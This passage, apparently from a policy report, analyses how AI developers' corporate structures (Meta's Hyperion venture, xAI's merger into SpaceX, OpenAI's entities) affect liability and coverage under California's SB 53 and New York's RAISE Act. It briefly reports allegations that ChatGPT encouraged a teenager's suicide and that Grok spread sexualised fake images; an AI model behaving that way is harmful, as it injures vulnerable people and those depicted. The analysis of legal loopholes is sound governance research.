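Meta's argument has some merit, because it has promised only four years of rent and much of the campus's long-term value depends on who uses it afterwards. But Meta can keep renewing for 20 years, so it also decides whether anyone needs to look for another tenant. Jonathan Weil, a columnist at *The Wall Street Journal*, has questioned whether other tenants could use facilities designed for Meta's AI work. If few could, Meta's decision to stay or leave would matter more than anything the venture did to market the site.

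Meta's auditor, EY, approved the accounts without qualification but listed the decision not to consolidate as a critical audit matter, a part of an audit that requires especially difficult judgment. EY wrote that the decision was "especially challenging" to audit because it was hard to determine which activities mattered most and whether Meta had the power to direct them. This was the only new critical audit matter in Meta's 2025 report, and IFR called it a "bright red flag".

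Deepquarry and McKenna reply that such a notice is not a finding of wrongdoing. The auditing standard does not link critical audit matters to questionable accounting, and most of them identify complicated areas. They add that the notice does not clear Meta of aggressive accounting either, and they take no position on whether Meta was right. This is the better reading. EY's notice is good evidence that the question was hard, and EY's approval means that it found Meta's answer acceptable under the rules.

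IFR also doubted that other companies could copy the deal with confidence, because another auditor might reach a different conclusion. In July 2026 Meta (2026) announced a similar venture with BlackRock to own a data centre campus in El Paso, Texas. BlackRock's funds will hold 80% and Meta 20%. The deal includes $12.5 billion of debt, four-year leases and a guarantee of about $13 billion. Meta did not say in the announcement whether it would consolidate the venture.

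SPEs account for only part of what Meta has agreed to pay. At the end of March 2026, Meta had signed $182.9 billion of leases that had not yet begun, on top of those already on its balance sheet. It also had $237.7 billion of other binding commitments, largely for cloud capacity, servers and data centres. The lease figure probably includes the Hyperion leases, but they are a small part of it. Even if Meta had to consolidate every SPE it sponsored, an outsider who looked only at its balance sheet would still miss most of these commitments.

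### xAI and the financing of chips

xAI has used off-balance-sheet debt too, as Bloomberg Law reported, in its case to finance chips. Hyperion's $27 billion budget is for buildings and long-lasting power, cooling and network equipment. The difference matters to lenders, because chips lose their value much faster than buildings do. Meta's annual report assumes that most of its servers will last about five and a half years. A lender to an SPE that owns chips must therefore get its money back quickly, and will have less to sell if the developer stops paying.

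Outsiders could also learn less about xAI's deal than about Meta's. As a listed company, Meta had to disclose its maximum loss and its reason for not consolidating Hyperion, and its auditor had to identify the difficult judgment. xAI was private in October 2025 and did not have to publish accounts. SpaceX now owns xAI and must apply the same consolidation test in the accounts it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission, so this kind of financing should become easier to see.

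### What this has to do with safety

These SPEs hold buildings or chips, while the models, the staff who test them and the records of those tests stay with the developer. Blue Owl's stake in a Louisiana data centre would not affect a regulator's ability to find out whether Meta had tested a model for dangerous capabilities. The studies of SPEs concern profits and taxes, so they are not evidence that SPEs help developers hide unsafe models.

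SPEs could matter much more to a regulator trying to measure a developer's computing capacity. Suppose a regulator required special inspections for any developer with at least one gigawatt of data centres (the size of a large data centre is commonly stated as electric power). The El Paso campus will provide one gigawatt, and Meta will at first be its only occupant. If the regulator counted only data centres owned by a developer or its majority-owned subsidiaries, it would attribute none of El Paso to Meta. If it divided capacity according to ownership, it would attribute a fifth of a gigawatt to Meta. It would attribute the full gigawatt to Meta only if it counted capacity according to use.

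The same applies to an SPE that owns chips, except that the regulator would then miss the computing hardware itself. A rule based on who has the right to use the machines would cover chips in an SPE, rented buildings and cloud contracts, but the regulator would still have to avoid counting the same campus twice, once for its owner and once for its tenant. Measuring the computation used to train each model would avoid the problem of ownership altogether.

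Meta's ventures are easy to find because Meta announced them. An obscurely named SPE that rented chips to a private developer would be harder to identify. As with Enron's tax vehicles, a regulator might know the entity's name but not its purpose, and would need to see the lease to find out.

SPEs can also hide financial pressure on a developer. If Meta delayed a model for safety reasons, it would still owe rent on Hyperion, and giving up the campus could trigger the guarantee. An ordinary loan would put similar pressure on Meta, but it would appear on the balance sheet. In February 2026 the rating agency Moody's criticised the largest data centre companies' limited disclosures, which "may not show the full picture" of their liabilities, according to IFR. A regulator judging whether a developer can afford to delay a release should therefore read the notes to its accounts as well as the balance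 sheet.

Because of the joint venture, Meta's accounts disclose the expected cost of the Hyperion campus, the date the leases begin and the most Meta could lose. If Meta had paid for the campus itself, it could have included the cost in its total for construction in progress, which was $61 billion at the end of March 2026.

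## Where liability sits in a group

The investors who bought Hyperion's bonds could study the entity that owed them money, and Meta offered a guarantee to reassure them. People injured by an AI model have no chance to study the liable entity or seek a guarantee beforehand. How much they can collect depends on which entity in the group is liable and what that entity owns.

Legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman use the term asset partitioning for the way the law divides a group's property into separate pools, each with its own creditors. If Larkspur Holdings goes bankrupt, Larkspur Compute's lenders have first claim on the data centre, and the creditors of Holdings get only what is left. If Compute goes bankrupt, limited liability normally prevents its lenders from taking cash that belongs to its owner, Holdings.

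Limited liability is easier to justify for individual investors than for parent companies. An investor with a few shares in each of fifty companies can't supervise them all, but would have to try if they could lose their house in a lawsuit against any one of them. A parent that owns all of a subsidiary already supervises it. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, cite Easterbrook and Fischel, who use a version of this argument to explain why courts have been more willing to impose liability on parent companies than on individual shareholders. In 1991 Hansmann and Kraakman went further, arguing for unlimited shareholder liability for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence).

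### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it doesn't have enough money to pay what a court might order. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that such a company may be careless because it has no financial reason to prevent harm it could never pay for.

Suppose Larkspur puts a risky new product into a subsidiary with $100 million. The product has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a $4 million precaution would halve that chance. Society's expected harm (the chance multiplied by the size of the harm) would fall from $10 million to $5 million, so the precaution is worth its cost. But the subsidiary can lose at most $100 million, so its own expected loss would fall only from $1 million to $0.5 million, and it skips the precaution.

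In general, suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the chance of an accident by Δp. An entity with assets A that might cause harm H gains from paying for the precaution only if

c < Δp × min(A, H)

where min(A, H) is the smaller of the two amounts. The subsidiary in the example would need more than $800 million before the precaution made financial sense. If Holdings had $2 billion and sold the product itself, it would take the precaution. The product and the danger would be the same, and only the legal structure would have changed.

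A subsidiary's assets should include the value of its future business, because its owner loses that too if the subsidiary goes bankrupt. A subsidiary with little cash but excellent prospects therefore has more reason to be careful than its balance sheet suggests.

The example also assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would excuse the subsidiary for taking the precaution, its expected loss would fall from $1 million to zero. That saving is twice what it would be under strict liability, but still much less than $4 million.

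Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence gives AI developers better incentives than strict liability when a disaster would bankrupt them. In one example, a developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety regimes. The last two columns follow from the example's numbers.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Damages the developer can expect to pay under strict liability | Expected harm to society |
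| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $200 million |

Society would do best with the comprehensive regime. Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic one, which costs it $60 million including expected damages. If a court would excuse any developer that had adopted the advanced regime, the developer would adopt that one instead, at a cost of $50 million. But if a court would excuse only the comprehensive regime, the developer would save money by staying with the basic one and risking bankruptcy. A negligence rule therefore improves the developer's incentives in this example but doesn't fully correct them.

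The developer in the table is a single company with no subsidiaries. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that liability can't give any company enough financial reason to prevent harm that would cost more than the company is worth. Corporate structure matters most for harms that a subsidiary could not pay for but the whole group could. For the largest disasters, even a group whose companies were all liable for each other's debts could not pay the damages.

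Compulsory insurance could help at either scale, since an insurer might charge a careless developer more. American law already requires such insurance for nuclear power. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers usually cap payouts and may be unable to price the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe.

### How companies responded to changes in liability

A company that wants to protect its main assets from liability for a dangerous activity can pay a small independent firm to do the work or use a subsidiary. The evidence on independent firms is mixed.

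Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied work that can make people ill many years after exposure to a hazard. By the time the victims sue, a small firm may have closed or have little money left. The study used a regression to analyse the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, a period that included changes in liability rules. It attributed roughly a 20% increase in the number of small corporations to the incentive to evade liability. This evidence is indirect, because a count of new firms doesn't show which of them took over dangerous work from a larger company.

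Austin and Alberini (2001), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, reached a different result by comparing American states that introduced strict liability for pollution at different times. After allowing for the possibility that pollution also influences which laws states adopt, they found that strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of accidental releases. Small firms may have specialised in riskier production, but their number did not necessarily grow.

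The oil industry provides a clearer test. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised federal liability limits and let states set their own rules. Of the 23 coastal states, 20 placed no limit on corporate liability. Many observers predicted that the large oil companies would leave shipping to small operators with old ships and few assets.

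Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found that the opposite happened. In Army Corps of Engineers data, about 20 of the largest oil companies carried 28.8% of the crude oil shipped by water within the United States in 1989 and 62.2% in 1990. Their share reached about 67% by 1992 and stayed there. The tonnage they carried more than doubled in the first year, even though total shipments fell. That is a very fast response to a law passed during 1990, so other changes may have contributed.

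Brooks explains the result with a simple model. A large firm can do a dangerous job itself or hire a small contractor that could pay only half the damages from an accident. Hiring the contractor saves the two firms money because victims bear the rest of the loss, but the contractor also takes less care. If a court is at least 70% likely to make the large firm pay what the contractor can't, the large firm is better off doing the job itself. When the damage from an accident doubles, that threshold falls to about 57%. Higher liability can therefore discourage outsourcing if courts are reasonably likely to hold the large firm responsible. Chevron similarly told Brooks that managing its own shipping was the best way to reduce its risk.

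We can learn little about subsidiaries from this finding, however, because Brooks counted the oil companies' shipping subsidiaries as part of the companies. Many oil companies had moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with names unrelated to the parent's. Exxon renamed its shipping subsidiary Sea-River, citing the new law as one reason but denying that it was trying to avoid liability. The companies kept control of their ships while legally separating them from their other assets.

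Akey and Appel provide the best evidence on the effects of shielding a parent from its subsidiary's liabilities, because they studied a change that companies did not choose. Before 1998, American appeals courts disagreed about when a parent had to clean up a toxic site after its subsidiary ran out of money. Some held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to, while others required the government to pierce the corporate veil. In *Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. The ruling gave parents more protection in the regions that had used those tests and changed little elsewhere.

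The study covers plants owned by 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. Akey and Appel compared plants in the two kinds of region, controlling for changes over time at each parent company and in the use of each chemical. In the five years after the ruling, toxic ground pollution rose by 5% to 9% at plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to the others. These plants also became 15% to 17% less likely to reduce pollution by changing their production processes. Output and employment did not change noticeably, so the plants seem to have polluted more because they spent less on prevention.

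Pollution rose mainly at subsidiaries in weak financial condition, as the judgment-proof problem predicts. A subsidiary that can easily pay for a clean-up gains nothing from its parent's protection from liability. The plants reported their own emissions, which weakens the evidence, but the ruling gave them no obvious reason to start reporting more.

An increase of 5% to 9% is significant but isn't evidence that protected companies became reckless. Other federal rules still governed how working plants disposed of waste, which may have limited the increase. AI developers face far fewer such rules, so the threat of paying damages may influence their behaviour more.

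Lee and Bansal (2024), in *Sweeping it under the rug*, examined 7,400 sites belonging to the 67 largest chemical manufacturing groups based in the United States. The most polluting sites tended to be several layers below the parent, and one additional layer was associated with 39% higher toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. The pattern was stronger when the parent's home state had strict environmental rules. In states with weak rules, heavily polluting sites were almost as likely to belong to the parent as to a lower subsidiary.

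The difference between states fits the idea that groups use layers to protect the parent, but it doesn't prove intent. A group may have bought a polluting factory and left it in the subsidiary that came with it. The 39% figure also doesn't show what would happen if a group added a layer above an existing plant. Akey and Appel come much closer to measuring the effect of legal protection itself.

A chemical group can leave a dirty plant in a subsidiary that owns little else, but an AI developer's most dangerous asset may also be its most valuable. If Larkspur Research owns the models, someone who wins a large judgment against it has something to collect. The judgment would be more likely to go unpaid if another Larkspur entity owned the models and licensed them to Research, leaving Research with the duty to test them but few assets.

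### When a parent pays anyway

A court may set aside limited liability, or "pierce the veil," if the parent has abused the corporate form, for example by committing fraud through a subsidiary or ignoring the formalities that keep the two companies separate. The tests vary by state, but many depend on whether the subsidiary was merely the parent's "alter ego" and whether respecting the separation would promote fraud or injustice. A parent can exercise ordinary supervision, such as choosing a subsidiary's directors, approving its large investments and setting its performance targets, without becoming liable for its debts.

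A parent is also liable for its own wrongdoing. *Bestfoods* upheld this direct liability but distinguished supervising a subsidiary from running its polluting facility. Akey and Appel explain that a parent might be directly liable if it leased the facility, operated it in a joint venture with the subsidiary, or had one of its own employees run it. Shared officers and directors are normal and do not by themselves make the parent liable.

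The ruling interpreted a pollution statute, so it does not settle cases about AI, but its distinction is a useful guide to what a plaintiff would try to show. If Holdings sets Research's budget and asks for a monthly safety report, it is behaving like an ordinary parent. If a Holdings executive with no job at Research orders engineers to skip a test, an injured person can argue that Holdings itself was negligent, without needing to pierce the veil. Finding out who gave the order is difficult, especially if the same person is an executive of both companies.

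The Exxon case shows that a court can look past a subsidiary to its parent. According to Brooks, after the Alaska spill the parent faced criminal liability for Exxon Shipping's conduct on the theory that it controlled the subsidiary. The government also argued that drilling, refining and shipping were parts of one enterprise.

A parent can also give up its protection by signing a guarantee, as Meta did for Hyperion. Banks and bondholders can demand a guarantee before they lend, and large customers may have enough bargaining power to get one too. Members of the public can't, so limited liability often leaves them the least protected, and they also have the least say in how the group is organised.

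Louisiana has made it harder to hold one affiliate liable for another. Its courts had decided such cases using a long list of factors, many of them common and lawful features of corporate groups. The Louisiana Legislature's *Act 277 (SB 10)* (2024) bars courts from disregarding the separation between two businesses merely because they share owners, directors, employees, offices or an accounting system, or because one financed the other or provides all its work. A plaintiff must have grounds that would also justify holding an individual owner liable.

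The change makes the law more predictable, and sharing an accounting system is poor evidence of abuse. But it gives parent companies the same protection as individuals even though, as Easterbrook and Fischel point out, parents need it less. The law does not affect statutes or regulations that permit or require officials to treat a group as a single entity, so Louisiana could still pass an AI safety law that applied to a whole group.

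### xAI as a subsidiary of SpaceX

When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, it kept xAI as a separate, wholly owned subsidiary. The deal was a triangular merger, a common way for one company to buy another:

1. The buyer sets up a new subsidiary.
2. The new subsidiary merges with the company being bought, whose shareholders receive shares in the buyer.
3. The acquired business ends up in a subsidiary of the buyer, with its contracts and debts still separate from the buyer's own.

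SpaceX bought xAI by exchanging each xAI share for 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. People familiar with the deal told Reuters anonymously that its structure would protect SpaceX from xAI's legal liabilities (*The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits*). At the time, European authorities were investigating claims that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had spread sexualised fake images of real women and children. Gary Simon, a corporate lawyer at Hughes Hubbard & Reed, told Reuters that "corporate insulation of stockholders from liability is a key reason" to buy a business through a subsidiary.

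Tax and debt were also good reasons to use this structure. The deal qualified as a tax-free reorganisation, so xAI's shareholders could put off paying tax until they sold their new SpaceX shares. xAI had also inherited $12 billion of debt from the social network X, and the combined company had then borrowed at least $5 billion more. Lenders can often demand repayment when control of a borrower changes, but the structure ensured that the purchase did not count as a change of control. One analyst thought the lenders probably could not have demanded repayment anyway, because their contracts made an exception for Musk and his affiliates.

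SpaceX had several ordinary reasons to use a subsidiary, so the choice is weak evidence that it was trying to escape responsibility for xAI's models. The deal also valued xAI at $250 billion, so xAI should be able to pay most damages a court would order, though market value is not cash and xAI's lenders have claims too. The legal separation between the companies would matter much more after a catastrophe, or if SpaceX moved xAI's valuable assets into another company.

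xAI's bonds became more valuable after the first reports of the deal. Bonds that had traded at 107 cents on the dollar rose to 113.5 cents, which Reuters attributed to SpaceX's stronger finances. Investors apparently expected SpaceX to support its new subsidiary even without a legal duty to do so. Like the sponsor of an SPE, a parent often has commercial reasons to rescue a subsidiary's lenders. It has less reason to volunteer money to people who are suing it.

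In May 2026, Musk announced that xAI would dissolve as a separate company, which could change where liability sits. If xAI merges into SpaceX, SpaceX will normally take on its liabilities. If SpaceX only retires the name or moves the staff, xAI may remain a separate legal entity with its own liabilities. An injured person would need to know which had happened before deciding whom to sue.

### Whom plaintiffs sue at OpenAI

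Lawsuits against OpenAI show how plaintiffs deal with a layered group. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI had rushed the model to market over safety researchers' objections. The case title names OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit parent, as do the titles of four more suits that Ramakrishnan lists, all filed on 6 November 2025 (*Shamblin*, *Lacey*, *Enneking* and *Fox*). The titles of two December suits, *First County Bank* and *Lyons*, use the nonprofit's new name, the OpenAI Foundation.

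These plaintiffs therefore also sued entities other than the one that sells ChatGPT. A shortened case title usually gives only the first defendant, so the complaints may name additional OpenAI entities. Naming a parent is easy but doesn't make it liable. The plaintiffs must still either show that the nonprofit itself did something wrong or persuade a court to disregard the legal separation between the entities.

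Microsoft does not control OpenAI, but the complaint in *First County Bank* also alleges that Microsoft approved the release of GPT-4o through a joint safety board while knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. If that is true, the plaintiffs could argue that Microsoft was itself negligent, regardless of its ownership of OpenAI. A joint safety board is supposed to reduce risk, but a company that takes part in one may also become responsible for its decisions.

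There is no clear evidence that OpenAI's structure has delayed any of these cases. In the cases about dangerous model behaviour that Ramakrishnan examined, AI developers argued that they had taken reasonable precautions, a defence that concerns the company's conduct rather than which entity acted. A dispute over entities could still arise later, particularly if a plaintiff is awarded more than a single defendant can pay. For now, proving negligence and causation seems harder than identifying the right OpenAI entity.

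### A clause that would have joined affiliates together

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the most expensive AI models, would have addressed this problem directly. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) told courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and make affiliates jointly and severally liable, which means that the state could collect the full amount from any one of them. A court had to do this, as far as the law allowed, if it found that both of these conditions were true:

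- In developing their corporate structure, the affiliates took steps to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability".
- As a result, the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages, or prevent a court order from working.

Suppose Larkspur moves its models and cash out of Research shortly before releasing a dangerous model, leaving Research with $5 million. The model injures people, and a court imposes a $100 million penalty on Research for violating the act. If Larkspur made the transfer to avoid paying, both conditions are probably met and Holdings could owe the whole penalty.

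The clause would probably not have applied to Larkspur Compute if Larkspur had created that company years earlier because lenders wanted a separate borrower, which is a reasonable purpose. The clause might not have applied to xAI either. Even if SpaceX wanted to limit its liability, the deal had ordinary tax and financing purposes, and a subsidiary worth $250 billion could pay a large penalty without help from its parent.

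A good argument for the clause is that it would have discouraged companies from leaving a risky subsidiary with too little money, because doing so would no longer protect the rest of the group. It would also have covered affiliates in general, including sister companies, whereas veil piercing traditionally reaches from a company to its owner. Most subsidiaries would not have been affected, because even in a group with hundreds of entities, the clause would not have mattered if the entity that broke the law could pay.

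The wording was a problem, though, because almost every company that creates a subsidiary does so partly to limit liability, and the bill did not define "unreasonably". The best evidence of a company's purpose might be advice from its lawyers, which a court usually can't see. Lenders to a data-centre company might also have charged more if they feared that its assets could be used to pay for an affiliate's misconduct. Careful developers could have faced these costs too, since nobody would know how courts would read the clause until they had ruled on it.

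The phrase "to the maximum extent allowed by law" also left open whether California could override another state's rules on piercing the veil. Courts often apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated, so a Delaware company could have argued that Delaware's rules applied despite the clause. The clause covered only recovery under the act, which the attorney general would have enforced. A hospital suing Larkspur for ordinary negligence would still have needed the usual grounds for piercing the veil.

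A fine based on the whole group's revenue would avoid the argument about motives, but it would not compensate victims. For private claims, a requirement to hold enough capital or insurance might work better than the clause, because it would apply before an accident and would not depend on proving why a company created a subsidiary.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Six months later, the clause reappeared almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE bill. The copied text referred to the recovery of damages, but the New York bill, unlike California's, listed only penalties and court orders as remedies the attorney general could obtain.

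The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 no longer contained the clause. The New York State Senate's amended text also dropped a ban on contracts that shift a developer's liability to its customers. The text gives no reason for either change, but the penalties changed too. The original bill set maximum fines of 5% of the computing cost of a developer's frontier models for a first violation and 15% for later ones. The amended version capped them at $10 million and $30 million. The bill applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on training, and such a company could usually pay these fines without help from its affiliates.

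The amended bill also added a sentence preserving a developer's right to argue that another person or entity was responsible for the harm, and that sentence does not exclude affiliates. If the attorney general sued Larkspur Research, the company could try to blame Larkspur Access, and the attorney general could no longer use the clause to make both companies pay together.

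## Regulatory arbitrage and the scope of AI safety laws

The clause that New York dropped would have mattered only after a developer broke the law. A corporate group might also arrange its legal entities so that the law never applies to it, or applies only to an entity with little to report. Lawyers call this regulatory arbitrage, which means changing the legal form of an activity, but not its substance, to get lighter legal treatment.

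### Arbitrage, evasion and ordinary planning

The standard account of regulatory arbitrage comes from the law professor Victor Fleischer, who describes companies taking advantage of "a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment" (abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer*, 2010). Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, repeats one of Fleischer's examples, a company that would be cheaper to govern as a Delaware corporation but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax. Its business is the same in either place, and the plan makes sense as long as the tax saving exceeds the extra cost of governing it as a Bermuda company.

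Arbitrage can also exploit the difference between two legal categories in one country. Pandora, an internet music service, bought an ordinary radio station to claim a different legal status and pay lower royalties.

The term is easy to stretch. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, finds little agreement about what it covers and objects to using it for every kind of legal avoidance. Larkspur, the invented developer, could do several things that an outsider might confuse with it:

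| What Larkspur does | What it is |
| --- | --- |
| Trains a powerful model and tells the state that it hasn't | Evasion, which is illegal |
| Incorporates in Delaware because it trusts the courts there | An open choice of jurisdiction, which the law offers to every company |
| Moves a data centre into a new company because lenders want a separate borrower | Restructuring for another reason, even if some legal duties change as a result |
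| Moves sales into a new company so that the company training the models falls below a revenue limit | Regulatory arbitrage |

A restructuring done to satisfy a lender can look the same from outside as one done to escape a rule, because they differ mostly in motive. A fair test is whether the company would have made the same change without the rule, but outsiders can rarely be sure.

Some companies engage in both regulatory arbitrage and evasion. The ride-hailing company Uber classified its drivers as contractors, a form of arbitrage it defended openly. It also built Greyball, a software tool that showed a fake version of its app to officials investigating the company, which Pollman describes as a way to evade enforcement.

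### What tax research has measured

The best measurements of arbitrage come from taxation. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) compares the profits that companies report in each country with the wages they pay there. Local companies in tax havens report about 30 to 40 cents of pre-tax profit for every dollar of wages, much like local companies elsewhere, while foreign-owned companies in Ireland report $8.

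Differences in the use of capital, such as machinery, explained at most 10% of the gap in profits relative to wages between foreign-owned companies and others. Tørsløv and colleagues estimate that in 2015 multinationals shifted 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens. A separate method, based on payments for services and interest between countries, produced a similar figure.

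Many of these profits passed through more than one country. About half of the profits that left the European Union ended up in tax havens outside it, such as Bermuda, often by way of Luxembourg or the Netherlands. *Are Two Better than One*, a study of American multinationals, also suggests that combinations of countries matter, since the most useful pairs were associated with tax reductions about three times as large as those associated with the most useful single countries.

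Public records show little about which subsidiaries earn a multinational's profits. Using Orbis, a commercial database that relies on public business registries, researchers could trace only 17% of multinationals' worldwide profits in 2012 to particular subsidiaries. Apple earned €55.3 billion in 2016, but the subsidiaries in the database accounted for only €2.0 billion of that.

However, profits are unusually easy to move, because one subsidiary can charge another for the use of a patent. Training a frontier model is harder to move because it takes a data centre and a large technical staff, and customers still have to be able to reach the model from wherever they are. The tax figures show how far groups will go when moving is cheap and the saving is large, but they don't predict how AI developers will respond to safety laws.

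A closer parallel is country-by-country reporting, which many countries have required since 2016 for multinational groups with revenue of at least €750 million. These groups must give tax authorities a confidential report listing every subsidiary and the group's revenue, profit, tax and number of employees in each country. *The Impact of Country-by-Country Reporting on Corporate Tax Avoidance* (Hugger, 2019) found that by 2018 the concentration of companies just below the threshold had risen by more than 20%. The published version, *Regulatory avoidance responses to private Country-by-Country Reporting*, found a stronger response among private companies and those with more aggressive tax planning.

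The threshold applied to the revenue of the whole group, so a group couldn't avoid it by dividing itself into smaller subsidiaries. To stay below it, a group had to keep its total revenue down, report it differently or sell part of the business. The revenue of the Taiwanese electronics maker HTC fell from 233% of the threshold to 93% after it sold much of its business to Google in 2017. Hugger warns that such sales can be unrelated to the rule.

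*Real Effects of Private Country-by-Country Disclosure* (De Simone and Olbert, 2021) found that corporate groups required to file country-by-country reports reduced their number of subsidiaries, particularly in tax havens and at the lower layers of the group. They also increased investment and spending on staff in European countries with favourable tax rules, so more real activity backed the profits they reported there, which made those profits easier to defend.

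### Who has duties under the two state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now use nearly the same definitions. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a final, amended version in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment adopted California's revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

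Three definitions in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) decide who is covered:

- A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer.
- A frontier developer is a "person" who has trained such a model or "initiated the training" of one.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

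Every frontier developer must publish basic information when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the main penalty clause in each law applies only to them. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no sales would therefore have some duties but face no fine under that clause, however dangerous its models were.

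Adding affiliates' revenue together closes the most obvious loophole. If Larkspur Access makes all the sales and Larkspur Research makes none, Research is still a large frontier developer once the group's revenue passes $500 million. But each law defines "affiliate" and otherwise uses the word only in this revenue test, so affiliates do not take on the developer's duties.

Applied to Larkspur, California's text gives these results:

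| Entity | Does its revenue count? | Does it have duties of its own? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larkspur Research | Yes | Yes, because it trains the models |
| Larkspur Access | Yes | No, unless it also trains a frontier model |
| Larkspur Compute | Yes | Probably not, because it supplies machines for training that Research conducts |
| Larkspur Holdings | Yes | Only if ordering or funding the work means that it "initiated the training" |

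Most of this is reasonable. Research has the models and the test results, so it is the right company to write the framework. The structure causes trouble when a duty depends on what another Larkspur company does or knows.

### Gaps between Larkspur's companies

A frontier developer must publish safety information about a new model when it deploys the model, which means making it available to a "third party". Larkspur Research licenses its models to its affiliate Access, which sells them to hospitals. Neither law says whether an affiliate is a third party. If Access is one, Research deploys the model by licensing it and must publish the information. If Access isn't, Research could argue that it never deploys anything, and Access could argue that it isn't a frontier developer.

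A court would probably reject the two arguments, since together they would let any developer avoid the duty by setting up a sales company. Courts must also interpret California's law liberally to achieve its purposes. The simplest answer to the arguments is that Research makes its models available to hospitals through Access, although this is not stated in the text.

Splitting the training between companies is a harder case. Suppose Research uses 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and a new sister company uses another 0.5 × 10²⁶ to refine it. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is above the threshold, but neither company's share is. A frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power, so each company could claim that it does not qualify. The state could reply that Research or Holdings initiated the project and intended to use the full amount. California's law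 does not define "person", which leaves the state with less to rely on.

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a person much more broadly, to include a company, a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert". Two sister companies that split one training run fit this definition well, so New York could treat them as a single developer.

"Acting in concert" probably requires companies to work together on the conduct in question, such as training or releasing a model. A broader reading, under which common ownership is enough, might make all four Larkspur companies one person and give Access and Holdings the same duties as Research. But the law would then have had no need to add affiliates' revenue separately, and courts usually try to avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless. Only a court, or a rule from New York's new AI office,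 could settle how much cooperation is enough.

The revenue test is also ambiguous, because the laws refer to revenue that the companies "collectively" had without specifying whether to include payments between them. Suppose customers pay Access $400 million, Access pays Research $250 million in licence fees, and Research pays Compute $150 million for machine time. The three companies have $800 million of gross revenue between them, but only $400 million came from outside the group, and consolidated accounts would count only that amount. The ambiguity matters only to groups near the threshold, which are the groups that changed their behaviour in Hugger's study.

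An affiliate also has to be under common control, and neither law defines control. If a frontier developer is a start-up with a large minority investor, the investor's revenue might not count towards the test unless the state could prove that the investor controlled the start-up.

Splitting a developer into several companies can also weaken legal protection for staff. California prohibits a frontier developer from silencing or punishing employees who report serious dangers, if their job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If the engineers who build Larkspur's safety filters work under contracts with Access, the ban applies to Research, which isn't their employer. California's general whistleblower law would still protect them, but they might lose the stronger rules written for AI.

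Incident reporting deadlines raise a similar problem. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, while New York gives 72 hours from when the developer determines that one has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that it has. Access runs the customer service desk and may learn of an injury first. Unless a court treats Research as knowing what Access knows, a group with poor internal communication could have more time to report than a single company would.

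New York's law also lets a large developer blame "another person, entity, or factor", such as an affiliate, for harm, but that clause probably gives Larkspur little protection from fines under the act. Those fines are for failing to publish or report, making false statements, or not following a framework, and the state doesn't have to prove that anyone was injured. If Research failed to report an incident, showing that Access caused it wouldn't help. The clause would matter more in an injured person's lawsuit for damages, although it only leaves the argument open, and the court could still reject it.

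Moving Research to another state would do little to avoid these laws. The RAISE Act covers frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, so selling to one New York hospital is enough for the act to apply. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers based in California and may apply beyond the state's borders. New York will also require large developers to file a statement identifying their owners.

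These uncertainties may last for some time. Only the state attorneys general can sue for the main penalties, so a court can interpret "third party" or "acting in concert" only if one of them brings a suitable case. New York's office can write rules in the meantime. California's Department of Technology cannot change the definitions itself, but it must recommend updates to them by January 2027 and every year after that. In doing so, it must consider whether people outside a company can verify who is covered.

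### Grok and Manus

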